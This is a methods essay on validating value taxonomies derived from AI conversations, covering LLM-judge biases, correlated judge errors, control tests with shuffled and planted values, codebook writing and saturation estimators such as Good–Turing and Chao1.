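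A value taxonomy could improve in the same way if researchers looked for results that count against a category, changed the category in response and tried again. Reusing a taxonomy is not enough to do this. When Zhang and colleagues matched Claude 4 Opus's descriptions of the models to the 26 older categories, they assigned each description to the nearest category. Some category is always nearest, so a value missing from the old taxonomy ends up under an old heading. Flagging descriptions that were far from every category would have turned the same step into a test. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* came closer to iteration, using pilot studies and human review to fit the older taxonomy to everyday moral dilemmas. But it chose a subset of that taxonomy, so it could drop values but not add any.

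Regnault's method also depends on the instruments having different faults. If all his mercury thermometers had used the same glass, they could have agreed and still been wrong. Whether the method would work with language models therefore depends on how much their errors overlap.

### Do models favour their own kind?

Recent work has made simple self-preference look smaller than it once did. A judge may choose its own bad answer because it favours itself, or because the question was too hard for it and it is guessing. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated the two by replacing the judge's own bad answer with an equally bad one from another model. On one set of open-ended questions, Llama 3.1 8B had a 39.1% chance of voting for its own inferior answer. Only 6.8 points remained after the researchers subtracted its rate for other models'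 inferior answers. For Gemma 2 9B, 22.9 of 43.5 points remained. Across their reproductions of four earlier studies, about half the results lost statistical significance. (The paper's abstract and introduction attach the figure 89.6% to different quantities, so the individual results are a safer guide.)

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the comparison. Ten models each repeatedly chose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, then rated all the selections on a seven-point scale. After the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that barely varied their scores, average scores no longer showed self-preference. The researchers then added labels saying who had made each selection. Selections labelled "your own selection" scored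 about 0.4 points higher on average than those labelled "another language model", and it made no difference whether the label was true. All ten judges showed this pattern.

For value coding, this suggests hiding who wrote the text. Huang and colleagues did not tell Claude that the text came from Claude, but they note that this is often recognisable. It would be easy to remove phrases such as "as an AI language model", which appears in one of their examples.

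The evidence that judges prefer related models has held up better. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four families of open-weight (downloadable) models compare answers from those same families in 9,312 trials. No judge rated its own answers. The study measured whether a family's answers did better with the related judge than with the other three, because the usual measure, whether a judge prefers its own family to the others, mostly reflects which family writes better answers. All four families did better with the related judge, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points, and controlling for human judgments of quality didn't shrink the effect. Judges also found text from their own family more predictable, and accounting for that removed 61% of the effect. A value coder might similarly be more willing to credit good intentions to phrasing it would have used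 itself, though this experiment measured preferences and not value labels.

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) provide evidence on labels that select training data. They trained small "student" models on answers that GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3 gave to 30,000 prompts, then had these three teachers judge the students in pairs. Their score measures how far a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' rates for that student, relative to that average. If a judge gives its own student 60% and the other judge gives that student 40%, the average is 50% and the excess is 10 points, or 20% of the average. The final score averages this relative excess over both students.

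For GPT-4o and Gemini, the bias score was 23.6% with one type of student and 27.9% with another. The score was higher when the teacher and the judge were more closely related: 19.3% in one test where one had inherited from the other through training, 8.9% for two models from the same series, and 2.8% for two from different series of one family. The bias was largest on subjective questions, which is a concern for value labels. The score for GPT-4o and Llama was close to zero, but that doesn't show that they are unbiased. If the two have similar preferences, each will rate the other's student as highly as its own, and the score won't detect the bias they share.

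### How much agreement is worth

When judges share errors, a panel of them is worth less than its size suggests. Suppose $K$ judges make errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of each pair have correlation $r$. The variance of their average error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{K}\,\bigl(1+(K-1)r\bigr)$$

For $n$ independent judges, it would be $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

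$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{K}{1+(K-1)r}$$

Eight judges with a correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to $8/5.2$, or about 1.5, independent judges. Adding more judges of the same kind barely helps, because the effective number of judges, $n_{\text{eff}}$, can never exceed $1/r$, which here is about 1.7.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority answer of 100 people as the standard. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) used pairs of responses with a known preferred answer. *SynthAVE* (2026) measured the errors of judges that checked labels for online shopping data.

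| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: nine models from seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five open-weight models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: one GPT, one Claude and one Grok model | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues: six leading commercial and five open-weight models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |
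| *SynthAVE*: 21 combinations of model and prompt | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

Kohli's nine judges agreed unanimously on 319 of 1,000 questions and were right on 90.9% of those. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right on about 99.99%. The effective number of independent human annotators on the same dataset was 5.8, so people share errors too, but much less than the judges do.

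Using different companies' models doesn't solve the problem. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, commercial models from different developers had an average error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among Google's models. Using more accurate models may make it worse. Kim, Garg and colleagues studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and found that the more accurate ones shared more of their mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance.

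Some of this may come from shared training material. *RoPoLL* (2026) found that 13 judges' scores correlated at 0.71 on a dataset that GPT-4 had annotated and at 0.49 on two that people had annotated, and it suggests that the judges had learned from similar scoring rubrics. That would be an example of the inherited-vocabulary loop, but the comparison is weak evidence for it because a wider range of response quality in the first dataset would also raise the correlation.

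All these studies used tasks with a reference answer, which value labels usually lack. Researchers could use the consensus of several human coders instead, but they would then be measuring departures from that consensus. Checking the models for contradictions wouldn't solve the problem either. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) shows that models that share an internally consistent mistake leave no contradiction to find. For example, five models could all label every hedged sentence "epistemic humility" and never contradict themselves or each other.

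### Giving the jobs to unrelated models

The most direct response to circularity is to have different models write the replies, propose the categories, apply them and check the results. Researchers should choose these models by how little their errors overlap on a human-coded sample, as well as by developer. Hossain and colleagues found an error correlation of only 0.07 between commercial and open-weight models, but the open-weight models were considerably less accurate on one of the two datasets, so choosing models with more independent errors can mean accepting lower accuracy.

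Researchers can also cross coders with writers, as Awuni and colleagues did, but value labels need one more correction. In a contest between two answers, a judge has one vote to give, while a value coder can apply a label generously to everyone. Let $P(j,w)$ be the share of replies by writer $w$ to which coder $j$ gives a certain label. For Claude ($c$) and Gemini ($g$), the extra labelling within families is

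$$D=\bigl[P(c,c)-P(g,c)\bigr]-\bigl[P(c,g)-P(g,g)\bigr]$$

Suppose Claude finds "ethical responsibility" in 30% of Claude's replies and 20% of Gemini's, while Gemini finds it in 22% of Claude's replies and 16% of its own. Claude's rate is 8 points higher than Gemini's for Claude's replies and 4 points higher for Gemini's replies, so $D$ is 4 points. People would need to code a subset of the replies to tell whether Claude over-labels its own replies or Gemini under-labels Claude's.

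Value researchers have tried parts of this. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Gemini 2.5 Flash applied categories derived from Claude to arguments by GPT, Claude and Gemini models. The researchers compared its labels with those of a person and two outside models and found moderate overlap. This design uses different models to propose and apply the categories, although Gemini 2.5 Flash was related to one of the debaters. It can't reveal categories missing from the shared list, because that would require unrelated models to propose categories from the same conversations.

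### Shuffled and unrelated text

Another test is to run the pipeline on material where it should find little or nothing. The simplest version gives a checker each conversation with labels from a different conversation. The approval rate for these swapped labels estimates $b$, the chance of approving a wrong label. If a checker approves 98% of the original labels and 60% of the swapped ones, the labels are so general that approval means little. Some swapped labels will fit by accident because labels like "clarity" suit many replies, so people would need to read a sample of them. Huang and colleagues describe no such control.

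Published label frequencies give a baseline for how many exact matches to expect by chance. The chance that two randomly chosen conversations both carry a label is the square of its frequency, which is about 5.5% for "helpfulness". The sum of these squares over all labels is the expected number of labels that two unrelated conversations share. It is between 0.2 and 0.35 based on Huang and colleagues' figures, out of about four labels per conversation. A second coder's labels would have to match the originals more often than this to show that the labels depend on the conversation being coded.

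Researchers can also give the model text with almost no value content, such as tide tables or parts lists, and count how often it returns "none". The result depends heavily on the prompt. For the shortened product titles mentioned earlier, Claude listed four values under the main prompt and none under the prompt for explicitly stated values.

The grouping stage needs its own control, because the algorithm is set to produce five top categories whatever the input. Researchers could run it on 3,307 positive abstract nouns from a dictionary. If the resulting tree also had practical, social and personal branches, those headings would reflect how English words for good things group together and reveal little about Claude's conversations.

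Sorensen and colleagues trained Kaleido to reject irrelevant values by pairing situations with values from other situations. These pairs are close to a shuffled test and could measure how often a coder accepts a mismatch. But GPT-4's lists determine which pairs count as mismatches, so people would have to check the pairs first.

### Planted values

The third test uses text whose values researchers already know. They might ask people to answer the same request in several ways, each favouring a different value, then mix these answers into ordinary ones at a known rate and run the whole pipeline. The results would show how often the coder finds a planted value, how often it reports one that isn't there, and whether the grouping step keeps planted values separate or merges them into broader categories.

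Those rates can correct the headline figures. If a coder detects a value in a share $s$ of the replies that have it and in a share $f$ of those that don't, and reports it in a share $q$ overall, the true share is

$$p=\frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

"Helpfulness" was the label for 23.4% of conversations. If $s$ is 90%, the true share is about 17% when $f$ is 10% and about 5% when $f$ is 20%. Estimates for rare values are even more sensitive to false reports. Most labels in the Anthropic taxonomy are so rare that one false report in 2,500 cases would be enough to account for any one of them.

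The planted values should include some that the coder is unlikely to look for. Loyalty to the company that built the assistant would be a good choice, because a model trained to present itself as impartial might miss it or give it a more flattering label. If Claude both writes the planted text and recovers the values from it, the test may only show that Claude can detect its own stereotypes.

Liu and colleagues' training experiments resemble this test. They planted one value at a time by training a model on it, and their scoring model consistently detected a shift towards that value. But the scorer was given the value to look for, whereas a model building a taxonomy has to identify and name the value itself. Ye and colleagues used prompts to push each model towards particular values, mainly to create enough variety for their statistical analysis. Their 693 combinations of model and prompt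 could also serve as a planted-value test if people first confirmed that the prompts had changed the replies as intended.

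## Writing definitions that another coder can apply

To plant loyalty in a reply, or to tell that a swapped label is wrong, researchers first have to agree on what the label covers. Many qualitative researchers write their codebooks in a format that Kathleen MacQueen and colleagues described in 1998, when they were working on HIV prevention at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Each entry has six parts:

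- a label
- a short definition, brief enough to keep in mind while coding
- a full definition
- an inclusion rule, for when to use the category
- an exclusion rule, for when not to use it, which often names the category that fits instead
- examples

*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a codebook for tutoring sessions that lists borderline cases. A "near hit" resembles the category but doesn't belong to it, while a "near miss" looks doubtful but does belong. Many coders would guess the reverse, so a codebook's headings need definitions too.

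Teams revise the entries in rounds. Two coders code the same text separately, compare results and decide whether each mismatch arose because someone misread the entry or because the entry was unclear. If the entry was unclear, they rewrite it and review the text they coded under the old wording. Some categories stay difficult even after revision. In *Auditing Support Strategies in LLMs through Grounded Multi-Turn Social Simulation* (2026), three annotators met twice a week to adapt an existing codebook for supportive behaviour, adding a few categories at a time. Their chance-corrected agreement ranged from 0.336 for "situational appraisal" to 0.935 for "presence".

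### Purpose and stopping conditions

In 2013, Robert Nickerson and colleagues published a method for information systems researchers to build taxonomies. The researcher first works out who will use the taxonomy and for what, then chooses one broad feature from which every category must follow. In their example, comparing computers by processing power requires categories for processors and memory, while studying how people use computers requires categories for the interface. Similarly, a team checking an assistant for deception would draw the boundaries of "transparency" differently from a team describing its tone.

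The researcher also sets stopping conditions in advance, then alternates between working from cases and working from concepts, checking the conditions after each pass. The objective conditions are that the researcher has examined all the cases or a representative sample, the last pass added, merged or split nothing, every category has at least one case, and there are no duplicates. The subjective conditions are that the taxonomy is concise, distinguishes between cases, covers the field, has room for additions and explains something about the cases. Nickerson and colleagues aim for a useful taxonomy because they don't think anyone can define the best one.

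Nickerson and colleagues define a taxonomy as a set of dimensions, with every case having exactly one characteristic in each. Values fit this definition awkwardly because a response can be both honest and kind, so "value" can't be a single dimension. Researchers can make each value its own dimension with two characteristics, present and absent, but a list of 3,307 labels then becomes 3,307 dimensions, far too many for a concise taxonomy.

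The rule against empty categories also needs care. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) adapted an existing value codebook to code what 1,500 people in 75 countries wanted from an AI system. Nine of the 51 categories, including "forgiving" and "democracy", had no mentions. Deleting them would tidy the codebook but hide a finding about what people don't think to ask of an AI.

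None of the stopping conditions involves a second coder, so a single researcher or model could meet them all with categories that nobody else can apply.

### Fixing the coding unit

Coders need to label the same stretch of text before they can compare their labels. Campbell, Quincy and colleagues (2013), in *Coding In-depth Semistructured Interviews*, ran into this problem with 101 interviews about economic policy research. One coder would apply a code to a single paragraph, and the other would also include the two or three paragraphs before it. A comparison would show a mismatch even though they agreed about the meaning.

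Campbell and colleagues had the lead researcher code a transcript, delete the codes but leave the brackets around each passage, and give that copy to an assistant, so that both would code the same passages. After several rounds of revision, agreement levelled off at 54% across all codes. They accept that the brackets may inflate agreement, because they show the second coder where there is something to find. Value researchers can avoid this hint by using a fixed unit, such as every response, and allowing "none" as an answer.

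The size of the unit affects which values a coder can identify. A sentence is enough to code an explicit statement such as "I'm not certain", but "You should see a doctor" could express care, caution or a wish to end the conversation. A whole response better shows what the assistant chose to include or leave out. Patience with repeated questions may be visible only across a conversation, but a conversation that starts frankly and ends in flattery could still be labelled "candour".

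It also affects how common a value looks. Suppose a value appears independently in a share $p$ of responses, and a conversation gets the label if any of its $n$ responses would. The share of conversations with the label is then

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

A value found in 5% of responses would appear in 40% of ten-response conversations. If each conversation had four responses, the 17.4% of conversations in which Huang and colleagues found "transparency" would correspond to fewer than 5% of responses. (Responses in one conversation are not really independent, so the true share would probably be higher.)

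### Three labels worked through

Suppose a team wants to know whether an assistant tells users things that matter when a more pleasing reply is available. The unit is one response, read with the user's message, and a response can have several labels or none. The team might start with these entries:

| | Honesty | Transparency | Candour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short definition | Refusing to mislead | Showing what an answer rests on | Volunteering unwelcome news |
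| Full definition | The response avoids or corrects a falsehood when going along with it would have been easier. | The response reveals its sources, assumptions, limits or uncertainty, so that the user can judge how far to trust it. | The response raises something relevant that the user probably doesn't want to hear and didn't ask about. |
| Use when | The user wants or relies on a false statement, and the response declines or corrects it. | The response reveals how the assistant reached the answer or how sure it is. | The point is relevant, unwelcome and unrequested. |
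| Do not use when | The response is merely accurate. | The response is merely clear, or explains the topic and not the basis of the answer. | The user asked for criticism, or the point concerns the assistant's own limits (use transparency). |
| Example | Declining to call a car accident-free after the user has mentioned a crash | "This estimate uses the 2019 price list." | Fixing the commas in a business plan, as requested, and adding that the rent exceeds the income |

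Now take three invented replies:

- A manager wants a reference praising a former employee's punctuality, but mentions that he was often late. The assistant answers, "I'd leave out punctuality and write about how well he treated customers."
- A homeowner asks what a loft conversion costs. The assistant answers, "Probably £40,000 to £60,000, but I'm going by typical prices and know nothing about your roof."
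- A poet pastes in a poem and the rules of a competition, and asks for a spelling check. The assistant answers, "I've fixed two typos. The poem has 52 lines and the limit is 40, so it would be disqualified."

The reference is a case of honesty because the manager wanted a false statement, and not of candour because the manager already knows about the lateness. The loft estimate is a case of transparency, and the warning about the poem is a case of candour. Given only the labels, a coder could reasonably have called all three replies honest.

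A fourth reply is harder to label. A novelist shares an opening chapter and asks, "What do you think?" The assistant answers, "The dialogue is lively, but nothing happens for ten pages, and most agents would stop reading." One reader gives this no label, because someone who asks for an opinion has asked for criticism. Another calls it candour, because people who ask this often want encouragement and the assistant could have offered only praise. The entry needs to change because both readers followed it and still disagreed.

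The team's purpose settles the matter. It wants to know what the assistant does when a more pleasing reply is available, and here one was. The full definition can drop "and didn't ask about", and the two rules for candour can become:

- **Use when** the response makes a relevant, unwelcome point that it could have left out and still answered the question. A general request for an opinion does not count as a request for criticism.
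- **Do not use when** the user asked for faults or a verdict, or the point concerns the assistant's own limits.

The reply to the novelist now counts as candour, but it would not if the question had been "What are the chapter's weaknesses?" The coders then recheck the earlier replies. The reply about the poem keeps its label because the assistant could have corrected only the spelling. A team collecting examples of unprompted warnings for training data might reasonably decide not to label the reply to the novelist as candour.

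### How model-induced lists compare

Model-induced lists rarely come with this much guidance. The procedure that Huang and colleagues describe has no step for writing inclusion or exclusion rules. The ten values that users expressed most often include both "clarity" (2.2%) and "clear communication" (1.4%), and both "accuracy" (1.4%) and "precision" (1.0%). Anyone coding new conversations with this list would have to invent the difference between the values in each pair. "Patient autonomy" and "learner autonomy" are easier to apply because each names a setting, but someone still has to decide whether they are one value or two. The list doesn't need such rules for its original purpose of describing a very large set of conversations, but it can't serve as a codebook without them.

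Codebooks written by people can have similar gaps. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale coded "truthful" and "honest" separately, and found "truthful" in 49% of answers and "honest" in 9%. "Truthful" covered people who wanted cited sources, expert consensus or unpopular views. When respondents asked an AI to admit uncertainty, the coders used "interpretability" and "prudence", but under the entries above this would be "transparency". The two human coders also differed consistently in how they read several codes, including "customisation". A consistent difference suggests an unclear definition more than carelessness, and the researchers recommend developing the codebook jointly in future.

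### What a model can draft

He and colleagues tested several ways to combine models' work on a codebook with experts' knowledge. Two education experts had written an early codebook of 29 tutoring moves. Six models from different companies used it to label 6,595 things that tutors had said, and the researchers measured how much the models disagreed about each one:

$$D=\frac{-\sum_c p_c\log_2 p_c}{\log_2 n}$$

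Here $p_c$ is the share of models that chose category $c$, and $n$ is the number of models. The score is 0 when all models choose the same category and 1 when each chooses a different one. If three of six models chose "honesty", two "transparency" and one "candour", the score would be 0.56.

GPT-5.6 Sol then rewrote the codebook with different kinds of expert help. The six models applied each version to 4,032 other utterances that the experts had already coded.

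| How the codebook was revised | Time per expert | Match with experts' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Not revised | None | 53.4% |
| By the model alone | None | 53.1% |
| Experts edited the model's revisions | 0.9 hours | 52.0–53.7% |
| Experts answered the model's questions | 3.0 hours | 55.2–60.5% |
| Experts labelled disputed cases and gave reasons | 2.8 hours | 64.9% |
| By the experts over six months | About 300 hours for the whole project | 57.8% |

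The model working alone could identify unclear boundaries but not which side the experts would choose. Experts who edited its revisions added almost nothing. They did much better when they judged difficult cases without seeing any model's label and the model then turned their reasons into rules.

This doesn't mean that three hours can replace six months, because the experts had already finished the long project and brought what they had learned from it to the short tasks. They also labelled the disputed cases last. The test measured how well models, rather than people, could apply each codebook.

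Still, the results suggest that a model can find unclear boundaries, ask about them and turn reasons into rules. Both experts gave its questions the top score for raising distinctions they hadn't considered. But people who know the purpose need to decide the boundary cases, as with the novelist's chapter. They may also need to correct the model's tone. In *Human-AI Collaborative Inductive Thematic Analysis* (2026), one coder objected when a model described teachers' emotionally charged experiences in neutral terms, and rejected its category "Professional (dis)engagement" for a teacher who was still committed to the job.

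Models are less dependable at maintaining a codebook on their own. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale had a model read survey answers in sequence and keep its own list of codes. The codes were useful at first but became too broad or redundant as the number of answers grew, and the model rarely corrected them.

### Building a codebook together

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Human-LLM Collaborative Inductive Coding for Conceptualizing K-12 Educator AI Use*, give an unusually full account of people and models building a codebook together. They studied what school staff wanted from an AI platform, so their categories are uses and not values, but the method would suit either. They worked in four stages:

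1. Claude 3 Sonnet described 256 exchanges, each made up of a request, the AI's response and any follow-up. Two researchers reviewed the output and grouped the labels by hand.
2. The model labelled another 9,352 exchanges in its own words and proposed merges, and the researchers decided which to accept. They joined "create quiz" to "generate formative assessment" but kept "inquiry-based learning" apart from "project-based learning".
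3. Claude 3.5 Haiku applied the resulting list to 11,539 exchanges. It could answer "Other" and explain why, and people read all of those answers to look for missing categories. This produced 67 items.
4. Three people with backgrounds in education applied the codebook to 2,560 new messages. They practised on 289 of them in three rounds, then divided up the rest.

The final stage, which has no equivalent in the Anthropic values study, is the most valuable because it showed how far people could apply the categories to text that no model had already labelled. For each message, the researchers divided the number of codes that two coders shared by the number that either had used. The average was 0.52 for the narrowest categories. This measure does not correct for chance, and the score comes from the practice messages. The researchers say agreement was higher for broader categories, but the scores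 across levels ranged from 0.46 to 0.55, so at least one broader level must have scored lower than the narrowest.

The human coders added five items, including "school district finance" and "culturally responsive teaching", bringing the total to 72. The evidence only partly supports Liu, Sun and colleagues' claim that the model-assisted stages had missed these items. In their example from the second stage, the model labelled one request "creating culturally relevant activities", so the idea seems to have disappeared when people and the model consolidated the labels. The new messages also came from a later period, and some of the added uses had grown over that year. Applying the codebook to new data clearly exposed gaps, but the additions are weaker evidence that people notice what models miss.

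### Who should go first

Having a model draft the definitions and people edit them is the cheapest order, but it carries the greatest risk of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this with 410 crowdworkers, who assigned themes to quotations from community conversations with or without a model's suggestions. Those who saw suggestions were no faster, but they felt more confident and often adopted the model's labels. When the researchers judged the model against the labels this group assigned, its measured performance rose significantly. The paper also cites an experiment in which analysts who had seen a model's list of topics produced different lists from those who hadn't. A model's draft can therefore influence which categories people create as well as how they apply them.

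Some projects add human approval without removing this risk. In *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026), three models separately found themes in software developers' survey answers. Two researchers reviewed the reconciled codebooks, and the models then coded every answer without being able to add codes. Fixing the codebooks stops categories from drifting, but the researchers were still judging a list that models had written. It also removes the "Other" option that Liu, Sun and colleagues used to find missing categories.

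If people work before seeing the model's output, it can't anchor their first draft, though they still bring their own assumptions. The output has to stay hidden during later coding too. In Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's study, one researcher read all 1,500 answers and coded 400 before using a model. But she saw the model's labels before coding the full set, and noticed that they had made her more alert to "obedient". A second person coded a tenth of the answers without seeing the labels. Chance-corrected agreement on that sample was 0.49 between the two people and 0.55 between human and model. Anchoring could produce a difference in that direction, although this one is small.

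People and a model can also work separately and then reconcile their lists. This delays anchoring until the discussion, when it can still be strong. In *AI Coding with Few-Shot Prompting for Thematic Analysis* (2025), human reviewers often found themselves defending ChatGPT's codes against one another. Discussion between people has a similar problem. Campbell and colleagues raised agreement from 54% to 96% by discussing their differences, but the research assistant gave way in 69% of the cases they resolved. They attribute this to the lead researcher's greater knowledge but admit that deference could produce the same result. Coders should therefore keep a record of their original labels and report agreement from before the discussion.

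Leaving people out avoids human anchoring, but models can then reach agreement by removing useful distinctions. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) describes a loop in which four models label the errors of AI agents, discuss their differences and revise the taxonomy until they agree closely enough or run out of rounds. The models can merge categories when they revise. In a taxonomy of values, merging honesty, transparency and candour would probably raise agreement at once, but it would also erase the distinction the team wanted to study.

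Two people who know a value taxonomy's purpose could draft entries from a sample of responses while a model separately drafts its own from the same sample. Categories that appear in only one draft deserve the closest look. After reconciling the drafts, the team should give the codebook and some new responses to coders who didn't help write it, because people who have argued over an entry may share an understanding they never wrote down.

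## Judging whether the list of values is complete

A codebook can define every category well and still omit some values. Qualitative researchers usually decide that a list is long enough when it reaches saturation, the point at which further data yield few or no new categories. They need to apply this criterion carefully even when people do all the coding. When a model does the coding, new categories may stop appearing because the model cannot produce more names, even though the text still contains values missing from the list.

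### Saturation in interview research

The sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss introduced theoretical saturation in 1967, in *The Discovery of Grounded Theory*. A researcher building a theory looks for people and situations that might add something to a category, and stops when new cases only repeat the old ones. Glaser and Strauss applied this test to one category at a time, but many researchers later used the term more loosely, to mean that new interviews had stopped producing new codes. New codes are easier to count, and funders and ethics committees wanted a number of interviews in advance.

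In *How Many Interviews Are Enough?*, Guest, Bunce and Johnson (2006) coded 60 interviews with women at high risk of HIV in Ghana and Nigeria, and recorded how the codebook changed after every six transcripts. The 30 Ghanaian interviews produced 109 codes, of which 80 came from the first six interviews and 100 from the first twelve. But all the women answered the same questions in the same order, which made repetition likely. People who talk to an AI assistant choose their own questions, so the values in their conversations may take longer to start repeating.

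Small samples also favour common themes. By the formula used earlier for values in conversations, $1-(1-p)^n$, six randomly chosen interviews have a 98% chance of including a theme that half the population would raise, but only a 6% chance of including one that 1% would raise. A 95% chance of including the rarer theme would require 299 interviews.

Finding a theme also takes less data than understanding it. Hennink and colleagues (2017) analysed 25 interviews in *Code Saturation Versus Meaning Saturation*. They had identified the range of issues after nine interviews, which they call code saturation, but needed 16 to 24 to reach meaning saturation, where further interviews add no new sides to an issue. Common codes for concrete things reached meaning saturation early, while rarer codes for abstract things took longest, and some never reached it. Values are mostly abstract, so a team might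 add "candour" to its codebook after one reply and still need dozens more to find cases like the novelist's chapter, which forced a change to the definition.

Guest, Namey and Chen (2020), in *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research*, offer a way to check saturation while a study is under way. Earlier studies had often divided the themes found so far by all the themes in the finished dataset, a figure that must reach 100% by the last interview. The newer method uses three settings:

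- The base size is the number of early interviews whose themes form the denominator.
- The run length is the number of consecutive interviews in which the researcher counts new themes.
- The threshold is the share of new themes, relative to the base, that the researcher will accept as few enough.

In their example, the base is four interviews with 37 themes, the run length is two and the threshold is 5%.

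| Run | New themes | Share of the base |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews 5 and 6 | 4 + 3 = 7 | 19% |
| Interviews 6 and 7 | 3 + 1 = 4 | 11% |
| Interviews 7 and 8 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 3% |

The researcher stops after interview 8 and reports saturation at interview 6, with two more to confirm it.

A list can meet a 5% threshold and still be missing far more than 5% of the codes, because two interviews that add little are weak evidence about what the next forty will add. The researchers drew 10,000 random samples from each of three real sets of interviews and applied the rule. The median share of all known codes found by the saturation point was between 62% and 83%, depending on the dataset and settings. When they required a run with no new codes at all, the median rose only to between 69% and 90%. The lowest figures came from the set with the most varied participants.

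### Are the values waiting to be found?

Some qualitative researchers reject saturation as a test of completeness. Braun and Clarke, in *To saturate or not to saturate?*, argue that it assumes themes already exist in the data and a researcher can keep finding them until none are left. In their reflexive thematic analysis, a researcher creates meaning by interpreting the data, so another reading is always possible and "no new themes" has no fixed sense. They also suspect that studies reach saturation after a dozen interviews partly because they use coarse codes, such as "cleanliness of facilities", which saturate quickly. Saturation is also almost inevitable if the themes come from the interview questions.

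They accept that saturation makes sense in what they call coding reliability approaches, where several coders apply a fixed codebook and researchers measure how well the coders agree. A labelling instrument for alignment data fits this description, since its users want different coders to assign the same categories and have settled on a purpose, a coding unit and a level of detail. Within those limits, users can reasonably ask whether new text still requires new categories.

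The objection still applies at the earlier stage, when a person or model is inventing the labels. For example, more than one label fit the advice to the unhappy worker, and reading more conversations wouldn't settle which one belongs on the list. So a team can claim that a given coder, following given rules, finds few new values in a given kind of text, but not that nobody could find others.

### Counting a model's new codes

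De Paoli and Mathis (2024), in *Reflections on Inductive Thematic Saturation as a potential metric*, tried to measure saturation in a model's coding. They asked GPT-3.5 for the 15 most relevant themes in each interview, without showing it the themes from earlier ones. They then had the model compare each new code with a running list and add it only if nothing on the list meant the same thing. They divided the number of unique codes by the total number and took a lower ratio as a sign of more saturation. The ratio was 0.12 (66/534) for 39 interviews with software engineers and 0.39 (53/135) for ten interviews with teachers of data science.

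Flanders, Nungsari and Cheong (2025), in *Big Meaning*, object that saturation usually means new codes stop appearing, but in both datasets the number of unique codes kept rising in a roughly straight line. The arithmetic supports their objection. The first engineer's interview gave 11 codes, and the other 38 interviews added 55, or about 1.4 each. If every further interview added as many, the list would grow indefinitely even though the ratio would settle at about 0.1.

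The ratio also depends on choices that have little to do with the data, such as how many themes to ask for and how to merge duplicates. A model asked for the 15 most relevant themes will leave out things a participant mentions in passing, and those may be the rare ones. De Paoli and Mathis checked for leftover duplicates among the 66 codes by looking for pairs with a similarity score of exactly 1. Two synonyms would normally score below that, so the check could easily have missed them.

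Flanders and colleagues also object that the count of new codes depends on the order of the documents. If a long, rich document comes late, the count jumps, and if it comes early, the count seems to level off. They propose a bootstrap that shuffles the documents many times, counts the new codes in each order, and plots the average and the range. They applied it to the codes that three people had assigned to Malaysian news articles about refugees. The averaged curves bent slightly but kept climbing, and the researchers thought it unlikely that even two or three times as many articles would exhaust the codes.

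Flanders and colleagues also show that a stopping rule can easily mislead. Under the popular "10 + 3" rule, a researcher codes at least 13 documents and stops after three in a row yield nothing new. They applied the rule to two sets of articles on the same subject, counting only codes that appeared three or more times. A randomly chosen set met the rule with 9 such codes, while a set selected for richness met it with 22.

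The curves levelled off partly because the researchers identified the frequent codes only at the end, then counted each from its first appearance. A code that first appears in the last document has almost no chance of reaching three appearances, so the curve must flatten near the end. When the researchers instead counted each code at its third appearance, the averaged curves no longer levelled off. The sets still passed the 10 + 3 rule, even though more new codes appeared afterwards.

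Broader themes did level off in the same articles. The broad headings of a value taxonomy will likewise probably look complete long before the narrow values do. The top level of the Anthropic taxonomy is bound to look complete, because every item below it had to be assigned a parent.

### Estimating what a sample has missed

Ecologists have a similar problem when they count species. If a forest survey records many species only once, it has probably missed others. Value researchers can use the ecologists' estimators by treating each value as a species and each mention of it as a sighting.

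Suppose a model's labels for a set of responses contain 1,000 value mentions and 200 distinct values, of which 60 appear once and 30 appear twice. Let $n$ be the number of mentions, and $f_1$ and $f_2$ the numbers of values seen once and twice. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next mention will be of a value not yet seen:

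$$\frac{f_1}{n}=\frac{60}{1000}=6\%$$

To see why, we can pick one of the 1,000 mentions at random and treat it as the last. Its value would have been new at that point only if it appeared nowhere else in the sample, which is true of 60 mentions.

The Chao1 estimator, which the statistician Anne Chao proposed in 1984, estimates how many values exist in total, including the unseen ones:

$$S_{\text{seen}}+\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}=200+\frac{60^2}{2\times 30}=260$$

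This is a lower bound. If value $i$ turns up $\lambda_i$ times on average in a sample of this size, and its count varies randomly around that average (a Poisson distribution), then the expected numbers of values seen zero, one and two times are

$$F_0=\sum_i e^{-\lambda_i},\qquad F_1=\sum_i \lambda_i e^{-\lambda_i},\qquad F_2=\sum_i \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_i^2 e^{-\lambda_i}$$

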